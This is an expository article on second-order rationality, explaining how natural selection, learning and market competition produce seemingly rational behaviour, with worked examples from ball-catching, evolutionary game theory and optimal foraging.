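# Second-order rationality: rational outcomes without rational deliberation

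## What does it mean for an outcome to be rational when the process was not?

Behaviour is second-order rational when it serves a goal well because some process shaped it to, not because the agent reasoned its way to it. A bacterium swims towards food without understanding why food matters. A shopkeeper may charge the most profitable price without ever seeing a demand curve, if the shops that charged other prices went out of business. In such cases, natural selection, learning, market competition or the handing down of customs has produced behaviour that people usually credit to thought. Economists, biologists, psychologists and philosophers have studied such behaviour, mostly under other names, and still dispute whether it should be called "rational".

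### Catching a ball

An everyday example is a cricketer running to catch a high ball. He seems to need to predict where it will land, but he has poor information for doing so. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) plots the flights of three balls projected at 45 degrees towards a fielder 45 metres away, at roughly 22, 24 and 26 metres per second. One lands 5 metres in front of him, one where he stands and one 5 metres behind him. After 840 milliseconds the three flights have hardly separated, yet most competent fielders have already started to run the right way. Air resistance makes prediction harder because it can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent, and the fielder can at best roughly estimate the ball's speed, angle and drag.

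In 1968 Seville Chapman found a way round the forecast. Call the angle of the fielder's gaze up to the ball α. Its tangent is the ball's height above his eyes divided by its horizontal distance from him. Suppose the ball flies in a parabola for a total time T, with horizontal speed u. At time t its height is (g/2) · t · (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and a fielder who already stands at the landing point is u · (T − t) away from it. Divide the height by the distance and the bracket cancels:

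tan α = g · t / (2u)

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent climbs at a steady rate. The climb slows down if he stands too far back and speeds up if he stands too far forward. Chapman suggested that a fielder in the wrong place runs in whichever direction keeps the climb steady, which means holding d²(tan α)/dt², the acceleration of the tangent, at zero.

Drag and the force due to spin keep real balls from flying in parabolas. Chapman wrongly believed that these forces had a negligible effect, according to *Paradoxical popups* (2008), a physics paper on why some high balls are hard to catch. The rule works anyway. The ball's height above the fielder's eyes drops to zero at the end of the flight, so if the tangent is still positive at that moment, the horizontal distance must have dropped to zero too, whatever path the ball took.

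To see whether people run this way, McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled catchers while a bowling machine fired about 50 balls at each of them, at speeds that varied at random, so that the balls fell up to 10 metres short or long. The fielders waited for about half a second, accelerated until the acceleration of the tangent was close to zero, and then adjusted their speed to keep it there. It departed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches. The running speeds had no common pattern. Fielders sped up the whole way on long runs, but sped up and then slowed down on short ones. They were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to cover.

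A fielder who knew where the ball would land could go there and wait. McLeod and Dienes tested this by raising the launch angle to 64 degrees, which kept the ball in the air longer over a similar distance. Given the extra time, the fielder ran more slowly. This does not rule out that the fielder foresaw the landing point and chose to arrive at the last instant, but that would be a pointless risk, and the rule predicts the slower run without further assumptions. Following the rule gets the fielder to the ball in time without revealing where or when it will land.

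*Embodied Heuristics* (Gigerenzer, 2021) calls it the gaze heuristic, a heuristic being a rule of thumb that uses little information, and describes versions of it in other species and in rocket technology. The angle of gaze rose in these experiments, so popular accounts in which the fielder keeps it constant are simplified. The exact rule is also less certain than those accounts suggest, though in all these versions the fielder steers by angles. *Toward a Unified Fielder Theory* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2001) found that over a wide range of flights the angle rises at a decreasing rate, as it must if its tangent climbs steadily, but could not yet explain why people choose one path among the many that would work. *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching*, a later paper by McLeod, Reed and Dienes, adds that when the ball travels to one side, the fielder also controls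 how fast he has to turn to keep his eyes on it.

### Goals, constraints and expected utility

A goal is a result that behaviour can achieve or fail to achieve, in this case catching the ball. Constraints are limits on what the agent can do, such as top running speed, eyesight and the roughly three seconds the ball is in the air. The optimum is the option that best serves the goal within those constraints.

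When results are uncertain, economists usually rank options by expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* starts from prospects, which are lists of possible consequences x₁, …, xₙ with their probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. A utility function u gives each consequence a number, and the value of the prospect P is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

V(P) = p₁ · u(x₁) + … + pₙ · u(xₙ)

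If utility is simply money, a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected value of €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to €0, so a maximiser prefers the first bet.

Few people calculate expected utility before they act, and the theory does not require them to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, then some utility function exists for which that person always prefers the prospect with the higher expected utility. The person must be able to rank any two prospects, and the rankings must never run in a circle. The preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third prospect into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. The remaining condition, continuity, rules out one option being infinitely better than another. These conditions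 apply only to the pattern of preferences, so the theorem holds however the person chose.

As-if maximisation means that an agent's choices match those of a maximiser, whatever process produced them. Milton Friedman defended economic models of this kind in 1953, arguing that their purpose is prediction, not psychological realism. Gigerenzer, a persistent critic, answers that they fail at prediction too, and cites a review that rates expected-utility models' power to predict new data as poor to non-existent. Even if he is right about the models, as-if maximisation is still a useful description of the cases that fit it.

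### Outcome and process

The standard names for the two sides of the fielder's case come from Herbert Simon's 1976 essay *From substantive to procedural rationality*. Simon called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to achieving given goals within given constraints, and procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Plainer labels are outcome rationality and process rationality. Simon thought that economists mostly used "rational" in the first sense and psychologists in the second, which helped to explain why they so rarely read one another's work.

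Under the outcome standard, the only thing about the agent that matters is its goals. An outsider who knows the goal and the environment can work out the right answer without any psychology. Simon's example is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals without too many or too few calories. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, this is a linear programming problem with a definite solution. A household that eats this diet is outcome-rational whether it calculated it or inherited the recipes.

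The outcome standard sometimes doesn't help the person who has to choose. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest tour through many cities knows that one exists, but the number of possible tours grows so fast with the number of cities that neither he nor a computer can check them all. He can instead use a good procedure for finding a good tour. Expert chess players face the same problem. They seldom consider as many as 100 branches before a move, and they stop when they find a good enough move, which Simon called satisficing.

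People can also think hard and get a worse result than a simple rule would give them. In some experiments, people see a random sequence in which 70 per cent of the symbols are Xs and 30 per cent are Os, and earn a reward for each correct prediction of the next symbol. Almost nobody predicts X every time; the only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists at the Rand Corporation. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about 70 per cent of the time, which makes them right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of trials. Always predicting X would make them right on 70 per cent. Looking for patterns is generally a sensible habit, but in this environment it lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points.

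### Three meanings of "rational"

Thirty years after Simon, the biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three senses of rationality by discipline, which Bhui, Dorst and colleagues summarise in *The roots of rationality*. Psychologists and philosophers use PP-rationality, which requires the reasoning behind a decision to be appropriate. Economists use E-rationality, which requires choices to be consistent, so that one stable ranking of options could account for all of them, whatever process produced them. Biologists use B-rationality, which requires behaviour to maximise fitness, meaning the expected reproductive success of an organism or a heritable type.

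PP-rationality is close to Simon's process standard. The other two disregard the process, but E-rationality allows any goal, while B-rationality judges behavior by fitness, whatever the agent wants. A person who thinks hard about whether to have children, decides against it and never wavers may satisfy PP and E completely and still fail B. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, by contrast, serves its fitness well without any reasoning. It swims straight or tumbles into a new direction, and it tumbles less often when its sensors detect a rising concentration of food.

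Inconsistent choices can also serve an animal's fitness better than consistent ones. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) takes two examples from Kacelnik and his co-authors. Some animals occasionally pick a source that gives them less food, which makes their choices look circular but benefits them by letting them notice when conditions change. Female ruffs, a kind of wading bird, do worse when they obey the constant-ratio rule, a consistency requirement under which a new option must not alter the relative odds of choosing between the old ones.

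Berg and Gigerenzer add a human case, adapted from the economist Ariel Rubinstein. A shopper prefers item a to b and b to c, but has no time to read a long catalogue, so she looks only at the first and last items and takes the one she prefers. If the catalogue contains all three items, she picks b when it opens with c and ends with b, but a when it opens with a and ends with c. An observer who sees only the set of items and her purchases will conclude that she ranks b above a and also a above b. She fails the consistency test, but if her time is valuable enough, she may do as well as someone who read every page.

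Kacelnik and his co-authors define biological rationality as *consistent* fitness maximisation, so every B-rational choice must also be E-rational. The sampling animals seem to be exceptions only because the observer lists their options by the food they yield at once. If the list includes the information that each option brings, the choices may well be consistent. Berg and Gigerenzer regard this dependence on how the options are described as a fault of the consistency standard. For example, someone who picks an apple on Monday and an orange on Tuesday is inconsistent or not depending on whether the day counts as part of the option. A charge of inconsistency does always depend on somebody's description of the options, which makes it hard to infer a goal from behaviour alone.

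### The term and its neighbours

"Second-order rationality" is not a settled term. The legal scholar Richard Epstein took up the debate over cognitive bias and paternalism in a 2006 book chapter, *Second-Order Rationality*. Behavioural economists had catalogued many errors of judgement, and some writers concluded that the law should protect people from their own errors, for instance when they borrow on credit cards. In *Behavioral Economics*, an essay from the same year, Epstein (2006) granted that the biases exist. He used "second-order rationality" for the next question of how widespread they are and how far people can overcome them through reflection, experience, feedback, routines, advice and supervision. In *The Dangerous Allure of Libertarian Paternalism*, Epstein (2018) called the idea "second-tier rationality" and put it more simply: people who learn from their mistakes count as rational,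 even if they never arrive at the ideal choice. Feedback and routines do shape behaviour from outside the single choice, but Epstein's people, unlike bacteria, know that they are fallible and deliberately try to correct their errors.

*Second-order rationality* is also the title of a post on the web forum LessWrong. The post uses the phrase in an unrelated sense, to mean reasoning about how rational other people are in order to learn about the world. In one of its examples, a prediction market, an onlooker revises a belief because others are willing to bet on it, without examining their evidence.

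Second-order rationality is closest to ecological rationality, which Gigerenzer and others study as the match between an agent's heuristics and its environment. Second-order rationality adds the historical claim that the match exists because some process kept the behaviours that did well. A rule that suits its environment only by luck has outcome rationality but not second-order rationality.

The first-order process is whatever happens inside the agent when it makes a particular choice. For the fielder, this is the adjustment of running speed to the changing angle. The shaping process lies outside the single choice and keeps the behaviours that do well. For McLeod and Dienes it is practice, since learning to catch would mean discovering the rule. The fielder's rule is a policy, which maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions.

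A represented goal is one that the agent encodes and uses in choosing what to do. A latent goal is one that behaviour serves and that explains the behaviour's form, whether or not the agent represents it. The fielder certainly represents the goal of catching the ball. He need not represent the goal of arriving at the landing point just as the ball does, even though that goal explains the form of his run.

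If a fielder worked out where each possible run would leave him relative to the ball, he would need a world model, an internal representation that predicts how the environment responds to actions. Choosing by such predictions is model-based. Model-free choice instead relies on stored values of actions, as when a commuter takes the road that has usually been quicker without considering today's traffic.

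### Six routes to adaptive behaviour

Learning is one of several processes that shape behavior. Bhui and colleagues distinguish six ways that agents come to behave adaptively, three within an individual and three across a population.

| Route | Level | What happens | Example of the timescale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Individual | The agent processes information within a single decision | The longest timed move in the board game Go took 5 hours 7 minutes |
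| Learning | Individual | Experience changes how the agent handles later decisions | Chess masters put in 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice |
| Development | Individual | Abilities mature as the individual grows up | Cognitive control takes 20 years or more |
| Market selection | Population | Unprofitable firms lose out to profitable ones | A Dutch flower auction clears a lot in 3 to 5 seconds; the Amsterdam stock exchange is over 420 years old |
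| Cultural evolution | Population | Practices spread or die out as people pass them on | The oldest language family goes back 10,000 to 20,000 years |
| Genetic evolution | Population | Heritable traits that raise fitness become common | Selection for digesting milk in adulthood has run for 2,000 to 20,000 years |

Of the six routes, only thinking includes deliberation, and not all thinking is deliberation. Bhui and colleagues use "thinking" for everything that happens within one decision, including quick rules of thumb and emotional reactions. The fielder's adjustment of speed belongs in the first row because of when it happens, but what makes it a good adjustment came about earlier, through the processes in the rows below. None of the routes is certain to succeed, because any method of improvement relies on assumptions about the environment, and every such assumption is misleading in some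 environment.

Thinking takes time and effort, so an agent that wanted to deliberate perfectly would have to work out how long to think, then how long to spend working that out, and so on without end. Bhui and colleagues infer that any decision system must contain some inflexible core that stops this regress, and they suggest that the slower processes may help to supply it. A chess player's sense of when a move is good enough may be part of such a core, since years of play can form it and she can use it at the board without reasoning about it.

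## How does natural selection produce behaviour that looks calculated?

Natural selection can improve the behaviour of organisms that cannot learn or think. It requires only that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents and that some types leave more offspring than others. Types that leave more offspring than average then make up a larger share of the next generation. *E. coli* steers towards food because bacteria that did so left more descendants than those that did not.

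The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1974) saw Darwin's theory as a model for psychology because it explains good design by a process that has no intelligence. He argued that an account of intelligence fails if it relies on an intelligent Creator, or on clever little people at the controls of the nervous system, because it assumes the intelligence it is meant to explain.

### The replicator equation

If 1 per cent of a population carries a heritable trait that gives its bearers 10 per cent more offspring than everyone else, the ratio of bearers to non-bearers grows by 10 per cent each generation. Bearers become the majority after 49 generations and pass 99 per cent after 97.

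The replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978, describes the same growth in continuous time:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to type i, dxᵢ/dt is the rate at which that share changes, and x is the list of all the shares. The fitness of type i in a population with that make-up is fᵢ(x), and the average fitness is f̄(x). A type's share grows while its fitness is above average and shrinks while it is below. The equation assumes a very large population in which offspring copy their parents exactly, so a type with no members stays absent.

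Fitness depends on x because a type's success often depends on what the others are doing. Selection therefore falls under game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

### Hawks and doves

John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed the best-known case in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973). Two animals compete for a prize that adds V to the winner's fitness. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it suffers an injury or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that costs C. Two doves share the prize. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average earnings are:

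| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 1 |

These amounts come on top of a basic fitness that all the animals share, so a negative number means fewer offspring than usual. If hawks make up a share p of the population and animals meet at random, then on average

a hawk earns −1 · p + 2 · (1 − p) = 2 − 3p
a dove earns 0 · p + 1 · (1 − p) = 1 − p

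Hawks spread when they make up a fifth of the animals, because a hawk then earns 1.4 and a dove 0.8. At four fifths they decline, since a hawk earns −0.4 and a dove 0.2. If p is the share of hawks, the replicator equation becomes dp/dt = p · (1 − p) · (1 − 2p), which is positive below one half and negative above it. Any population that contains both types therefore moves towards an even split.

Game theorists get the same number by assuming rational players. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by being the only one to switch. In the only equilibrium where both players of this game use the same strategy, each plays hawk with probability V/C, which is one half. At that probability the opponent earns 0.5 from either choice, so has no reason to prefer either. A population of animals born as hawks or doves reaches the same proportions without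 any animal computing anything.

At the even split, the animals earn 0.5 each on average, half of what they would earn if all of them were doves. But an all-dove population cannot last, because the first hawk to appear in it earns 2.

### Strategies that resist invasion

Maynard Smith and Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy for behaviour that, once common, keeps out rare alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the definition that Maynard Smith later settled on. Write π(a | b) for what strategy a earns against strategy b. Strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either

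π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or
π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

While mutants are rare, nearly every opponent plays σ, so the first line settles most cases. If the first line gives a tie, the second compares payoffs in the few encounters with mutants. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both use strategy A, and 1 each otherwise. A population that uses only strategy B is in a Nash equilibrium, since a lone player who switches to A gains nothing. But when two A players meet, they earn 2 each, so A spreads.

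The hawk-dove equilibrium satisfies the second condition for evolutionary stability. Every strategy earns 0.5 against an opponent who plays hawk half the time. Against a mutant that plays hawk with probability q, the half-and-half strategy earns 1.5 − 2q, while another such mutant earns 1 − 2q². The difference is 2 · (q − ½)², which is positive whenever q ≠ ½. Some games have no evolutionarily stable strategy, including ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

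### What selection guarantees

Viossat (2011) calls the extent of this agreement between selection and rational choice a key issue in evolutionary game theory. For Viossat, the most basic test is whether strictly dominated strategies disappear. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative earns more whatever the other players do.

Every stable rest point of the replicator dynamic is a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point, each type's share of the population is constant, so every type present earns the average payoff. If the point is not an equilibrium, some absent type would earn more than the average. A few copies of that type would multiply and move the population away from the rest point, which is therefore unstable.

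Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator dynamic if every strategy is present at the start. The proof is short when one pure strategy dominates another. Suppose type j always earns less than type i, by at least d. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio xⱼ/xᵢ changes at the rate fⱼ − fᵢ, which is at most −d. The ratio therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−dt), and j's share falls towards zero.

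In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the dominated strategy because each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Selection therefore removes cooperators from any population that contains a defector type. This leaves everyone worse off than before, since two cooperators do better than two defectors. The replicator dynamic thus reproduces a well-known drawback of individual rationality as well as its strengths.

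In *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) extended the guarantee from this one equation to all "convex monotonic" dynamics, in which any mixture of strategies that earns more than a single strategy also has a higher average growth rate. They also showed that when growth rates depend on current payoffs but violate this condition, dominated strategies can survive in some games. A weakly dominated strategy, which never does better than its rival and sometimes does worse, can still survive if it does equally well for long enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Skyrms found games in which the replicator dynamic almost always ends with such a strategy still in use.

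### Dominated strategies that survive

Even strictly dominated strategies can survive if individuals change strategy other than by copying. Under the Smith dynamic, agents occasionally compare their own strategy with the others and may switch to one that currently has a higher payoff, even if nobody is using it yet. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that this dynamic can keep a strictly dominated strategy in use for ever, even though switching this way seems more rational than copying.

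Hofbauer and Sandholm started from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it. Under the Smith dynamic, the population cycles endlessly, with paper spreading when rock is common, then scissors, then rock again. They then added a fourth strategy, Twin, which is identical to scissors. Agents who would gain by switching to scissors would gain just as much from Twin, so they switch to both at the same rate, and the two end up equally common. Finally, Hofbauer and Sandholm lowered Twin's payoff slightly. Scissors now has a higher payoff than Twin in every situation, but Twin still gains new players in each cycle. From most starting points, its share of the population repeatedly rises above one sixth.

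Under the replicator dynamic, the same small penalty would eliminate Twin. Each type grows in proportion to its present numbers, so a type that has become rare gets no extra growth to help it catch up.

The general theorem applies to every dynamic with four properties. Growth rates change continuously with payoffs and shares. Away from equilibrium, strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow faster. The population keeps changing as long as someone could gain by switching strategies. An unused strategy attracts players if it is a best reply to what the others are doing. The dominated strategy survives only because the population never settles. If payoffs stopped changing, even simple rules would lead agents to the best option.

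Genetic inheritance lacks the fourth property, because a type with no members leaves no offspring. The theorem is therefore a bigger problem for claims about people who choose their strategies than for claims about genes. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) showed in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* that dominated strategies can also survive among imitators if their method of imitation favours rare strategies or common ones.

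### Meeting one's own type

Akin's proof also assumes that all types face the same mix of opponents. Skyrms argued in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that dominated behaviour can spread when individuals tend to meet their own type. Suppose that a cooperator gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide its partner with 3, while a defector gives nothing. Each individual meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, of whom a share p are cooperators. Then

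a cooperator earns 3 · (r + (1 − r) · p) − 1
a defector earns 3 · (1 − r) · p

The difference is 3r − 1, so cooperators spread whenever r is above one third, however rare they are. Defecting would still yield a higher payoff against any given partner, but cooperators are more often paired with other cooperators. This is a form of Hamilton's rule, under which helping a relative can evolve, even if it reduces the helper's own reproduction, when the relative's reproductive gain multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the helper's loss.

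Martin Nowak and Robert May got a similar effect in the early 1990s by placing the players on a grid, where each plays only with its neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows runs of the model with different payoffs. When a defector earns 2.8 against a cooperator and cooperators earn 1.1 against each other, everyone is defecting by the sixth generation. When the defector earns only 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexist in a repeating pattern, even though defection still strictly dominates.

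These models show that cooperation could evolve this way, but not that it did. An explanation also has to identify what causes the correlation, such as kinship or offspring settling near their parents, because assuming that r is above one third assumes most of the conclusion.

### Reasons that nobody had

Ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest, which keeps it clean. They do so in response to a chemical cue, with no concept of death or hygiene, and would presumably also remove a live ant that had the cue on its body. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a philosophy blog post, uses the case to explain what Dennett calls free-floating rationales. There is a good reason for removing the corpses, but no ant ever had it. Dennett asks who recognised the reason and answers "Mother Nature herself", by which he means nobody.

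Nest hygiene is a latent goal of the ants' behaviour. Calling it a goal identifies which effect of carrying corpses made the behaviour spread, though it adds no cause beyond the cue, the response and the history of selection. Carrying corpses also uses energy and takes workers out of the nest, but neither effect explains why ants do it.

Dennett's favourite contrast is between a termite mound and Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Familia, the Barcelona church that looks rather like one. Gaudí planned his building in advance, but no termite planned the mound. The paper *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that this contrast credits human designers with too much foresight. Dennett weakened it in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), noting that some engineers work by habit and adopt whatever solution occurs to them. He regarded the difference between engineers and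 natural selection as one of degree.

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby generalise the point about ants, arguing that organisms execute adaptations and do not pursue fitness. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors. It responds to cues that used to accompany the problem, even when they no longer do. Human colour vision, for example, keeps a green car looking green from noon to sunset, but fails under the yellow light of sodium street lamps.

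The difference between executing adaptations and pursuing fitness shows when circumstances change. A person who pursued fitness would refuse contraception and donate to every sperm or egg bank that would accept them, but hardly anyone lives like this. People enjoy sex, sweet food and the company of children, which all contributed to reproduction more reliably in the past than they do now. Biologists call it an evolutionary trap when a once-useful response starts to do serious harm.

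### Why people want more than offspring

Selection favours leaving offspring, and humans can plan, so it is puzzling that people don't want only offspring and treat food and safety as means to that end. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, argue that the relevant information is split between ancestral experience and the individual. Ancestral experience has established that fatty food supplies energy, which no individual is born knowing, while the individual can see where the food is today.

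Rayo and Robson model natural selection as a problem between two parties. "Nature" knows s, the features of the environment that stay constant over evolutionary time, and selects the individual's utility function. The individual observes t, the local conditions, and chooses an action x to maximise expected utility. The best action depends on both s and t. Nature could tell the individual everything Nature knows and make offspring the only goal, or it could fix a response to every possible t in advance. They consider the first unrealistic for humans and the second too rigid for an animal that can draw inferences. The remaining solution is to build Nature's information into what the individual likes.

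In their simplest example, the ideal action is an unknown number σ, and fitness y equals −(x − σ)², so every departure from σ costs offspring. Both s and t are noisy estimates of σ. Let λ be the precision of Nature's estimate as a share of the total precision of the two. The best choice is then the weighted average

x* = λ · s + (1 − λ) · t

An individual who knows only t and wants only offspring will choose x = t. The individual will choose x* instead if its utility is

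U = y − (λ / (1 − λ)) · (x − s)²

The added term is a dislike of straying from s, which makes up for a fact the individual does not know. Suppose x is the number of days' food to store, and the best estimate is 10 based on ancestral conditions and 20 based on the individual's own observations. If the two estimates are equally precise, the individual stores 15 days' worth. If the ancestral estimate is four times as precise, the dislike is stronger and the individual stores 12.

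Desires and fears should therefore be strongest where ancestral information is good and individual information adds little. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers there worry more about polar bears than rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers meet so many more of them. A hiker hardly ever has a good reason to approach a large carnivore but often has good reasons to cross a river, so in the model the hiker's own judgement plays a larger part in dealing with rivers.

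The same reasoning covers learning from others. A second individual who sees the first one's choice can learn something about local conditions from it. In the example, when the first individual raises x by 6, the second raises it by 4 if Nature's estimate and the individuals' own are equally precise, and by 5 if Nature's is four times as precise. Rayo and Robson connect this with experiments on monkeys, which have no inborn fear of snakes but quickly learn to fear them after watching another monkey react with fear. Teaching them to fear flowers in the same way is much harder.

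The model omits mutation and reproduction, which is an important gap. Instead, Rayo and Robson let Nature choose the best utility function, as a metaphor for the end of a long process of trial and error. They show that a desire for intermediate goods would have served hunter-gatherers as well as any design could, and that wanting only offspring generally would not. They do not show that selection found this solution. The utility function they derive also still includes offspring, so their claim is milder than Tooby and Cosmides's.

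### When an organism counts as an agent

Giving an animal a utility function treats it as a single agent, which may not be justified. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha proposed that the organism must show unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits work together towards one overall goal. A cat's sharp teeth, meat-digesting gut and stalking habit all help it to survive and reproduce. An organism can fail this test because selection also acts on the genes within it. Some genes get into more than half of a male's working sperm, and can spread even though they reduce his fertility. Where such conflicts are common, no single goal explains the organism's traits.

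Jonathan Bennett applied a different standard, to behaviours rather than whole organisms. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he asked why anyone should explain a movement by beliefs and wants when chemistry offers wider and more precise principles. His answer, as Dennett describes it, is a "unity condition", under which explaining behaviour by a goal is justified when the goal ties together situations that have nothing simpler in common. If an animal gets food by digging, chasing, climbing and waiting, "it does what gets it food" covers all these cases, which no single stimulus does, and helps to predict new ones.

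The two tests can give different results. The ants' removal of corpses fails Bennett's test because one chemical cue accounts for all of it, but the ant as a whole may still pass Okasha's. Dennett doubted that Bennett's line is sharp, because what one theorist describes as a goal another can describe as a long list of reflexes. He is right that there is no exact boundary, but the longer the list gets, the more useful the goal is as a summary of it.

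### Are adaptive stories too easy to invent?

All of this assumes that biologists can tell what a trait is for. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many of their colleagues of dividing an organism into traits, making up a use for each one, and making up another when the first explanation failed. They called this habit the "Panglossian paradigm", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who finds a purpose in everything and says that noses were made to support spectacles. Some traits have no use of their own. Blood, for example, is red because haemoglobin is red, and the colour itself need not have been useful.

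Dennett defended adaptive reasoning in his 1983 paper *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, arguing that Gould and Lewontin had identified the risks of doing it carelessly but had no fundamental objection to the method. Ten years later he conceded to Lewontin that selection has no foresight and doesn't guarantee an optimal result, because it can only filter the variants that happen to arise. He wrote that there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight." Snails attacked by a parasite that castrates them, for example, may evolve the best defence, or they may die out and take the parasite with them.

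Some adaptive explanations escape Gould and Lewontin's charge of hindsight because they rule out results that a rival explanation predicts. R. A. Fisher's 1930 account of the sex ratio is the classic example. Most male northern elephant seals never mate, so a population with far fewer males could produce just as many pups. If selection worked for the good of the population, males should be scarce. Fisher pointed out that every pup has one father and one mother. If females outnumber males by three to one, the average male has three times as many offspring as the average female, so parents who produce sons get more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears at equal numbers. In many species where most males never mate, the sex ratio is in fact roughly equal.

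The hawk-dove model can be tested in a similar way. With the prize unchanged, doubling the cost of injury should halve the share of hawks, and a population that did not respond would count against the model. But the test works only if someone measures the value of the prize and the cost of injury independently of the share of hawks. A biologist who chooses the cost to match the observed share has fitted a story to the facts, which is what Gould and Lewontin complained about. Experiments on living organisms can avoid this problem by changing the costs and benefits and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted.

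## How well do animals, plants and insect colonies choose?

Foraging suits such experiments well because a researcher can set the amount of food and the distance between sources, calculate the best response, and compare it with what the organism does. Biologists have tried this with birds, fish, insects, plants and single cells. Much of the work builds on a short mathematical analysis of when to stop feeding in one place and move to another.

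### When to leave a patch

A bird that lands on a bush finds the first berries quickly and the later ones more slowly. If it always leaves early, it spends most of the day flying between bushes, but if it always leaves late, it wastes time on nearly bare ones. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave.

Let g(t) be the food gained in t minutes on a bush, and let τ be the average flying time to the next one. If the bushes are alike, each round of flying and feeding takes t + τ minutes, so the average rate of intake is

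R(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

At the best t, this rate is at its peak and its slope is zero. By the quotient rule, that happens when g′(t) · (t + τ) − g(t) = 0, which rearranges to

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + τ)

The left side is the bush's current yield, and the right side is the average rate for the whole habitat, including travel. This is the marginal value theorem, under which a forager should leave a bush when the bush's yield falls to the "average capture rate for the habitat" (Charnov, quoted in Dunning, 1988, *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*).

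Suppose that g(t) = 10t/(t + 4), so that a bush holds ten berries and the bird finds half of them in the first four minutes. The current yield is then 40/(t + 4)². With a flying time of nine minutes, the figures are:

| Minutes on the bush | Berries gained | Current yield per minute | Average per minute, with travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.3 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
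| 12 | 7.5 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The two rates meet at six minutes, where both equal 0.4. For this gain curve, the best stay is 2√τ, so longer flights call for longer stays. If the flight takes 16 minutes, the bird should stay for eight, by which time both rates have dropped to 0.28. If some bushes are richer than others, the bird should leave each one when its yield has fallen to the same rate, which means spending more time on the rich ones.

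The table also shows that a bird that stays half or twice as long as it should loses only about 11 per cent of its intake. Selection against smaller errors is therefore likely to be weak, which is a reason to expect imperfect behaviour.

### Why foragers stay too long

The theorem predicts the direction of behaviour well. Animals generally prefer rich patches and stay longer in them. Its exact predictions are less accurate, according to a survey of the tests by Nonacs (2001), *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*. The best match came from a laboratory experiment on starlings, in which the researchers varied the travel time between equally good patches. Eleven of the twelve birds stayed for the predicted time. For male dung flies, the "patch" is a female, and the male has to decide when to stop mating and look for another. They also came fairly close, stopping 14 per cent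 earlier than predicted. Bluegill sunfish feeding in ponds fitted the predictions much less well. Their average stays were 4 to 157 per cent longer than predicted, depending on conditions.

In 26 studies, Nonacs could tell whether the animals stayed as long as the theorem predicted, stayed too long or left too early. They matched the prediction in three, usually stayed too long in 19 and usually left too early in two. In the other two, both errors were about equally common. If the animals were simply imprecise, they should have left too early about as often as they stayed too long. Seven more studies contradicted the theorem without showing a direction, for example because the animals spent the same time in good and poor patches.

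Nonacs suspected that the theorem assumes the wrong goal. An animal that maximises its food intake may not be maximising its fitness, because it also has to avoid predators and perhaps find mates. He therefore simulated foragers that could starve or be eaten, and computed the best decision for every combination of energy reserves, remaining food and danger. In his standard case, a predator might be hiding in any patch, so every minute without an attack made it more likely that the patch was safe. A forager that moved on had a 5 per cent chance of dying on the way, and then faced the dangerous first minutes in a new patch. The best foragers stayed in patches longer than those that followed the theorem, which did only 21 per cent as well at surviving and 78 per cent as well at raising young.

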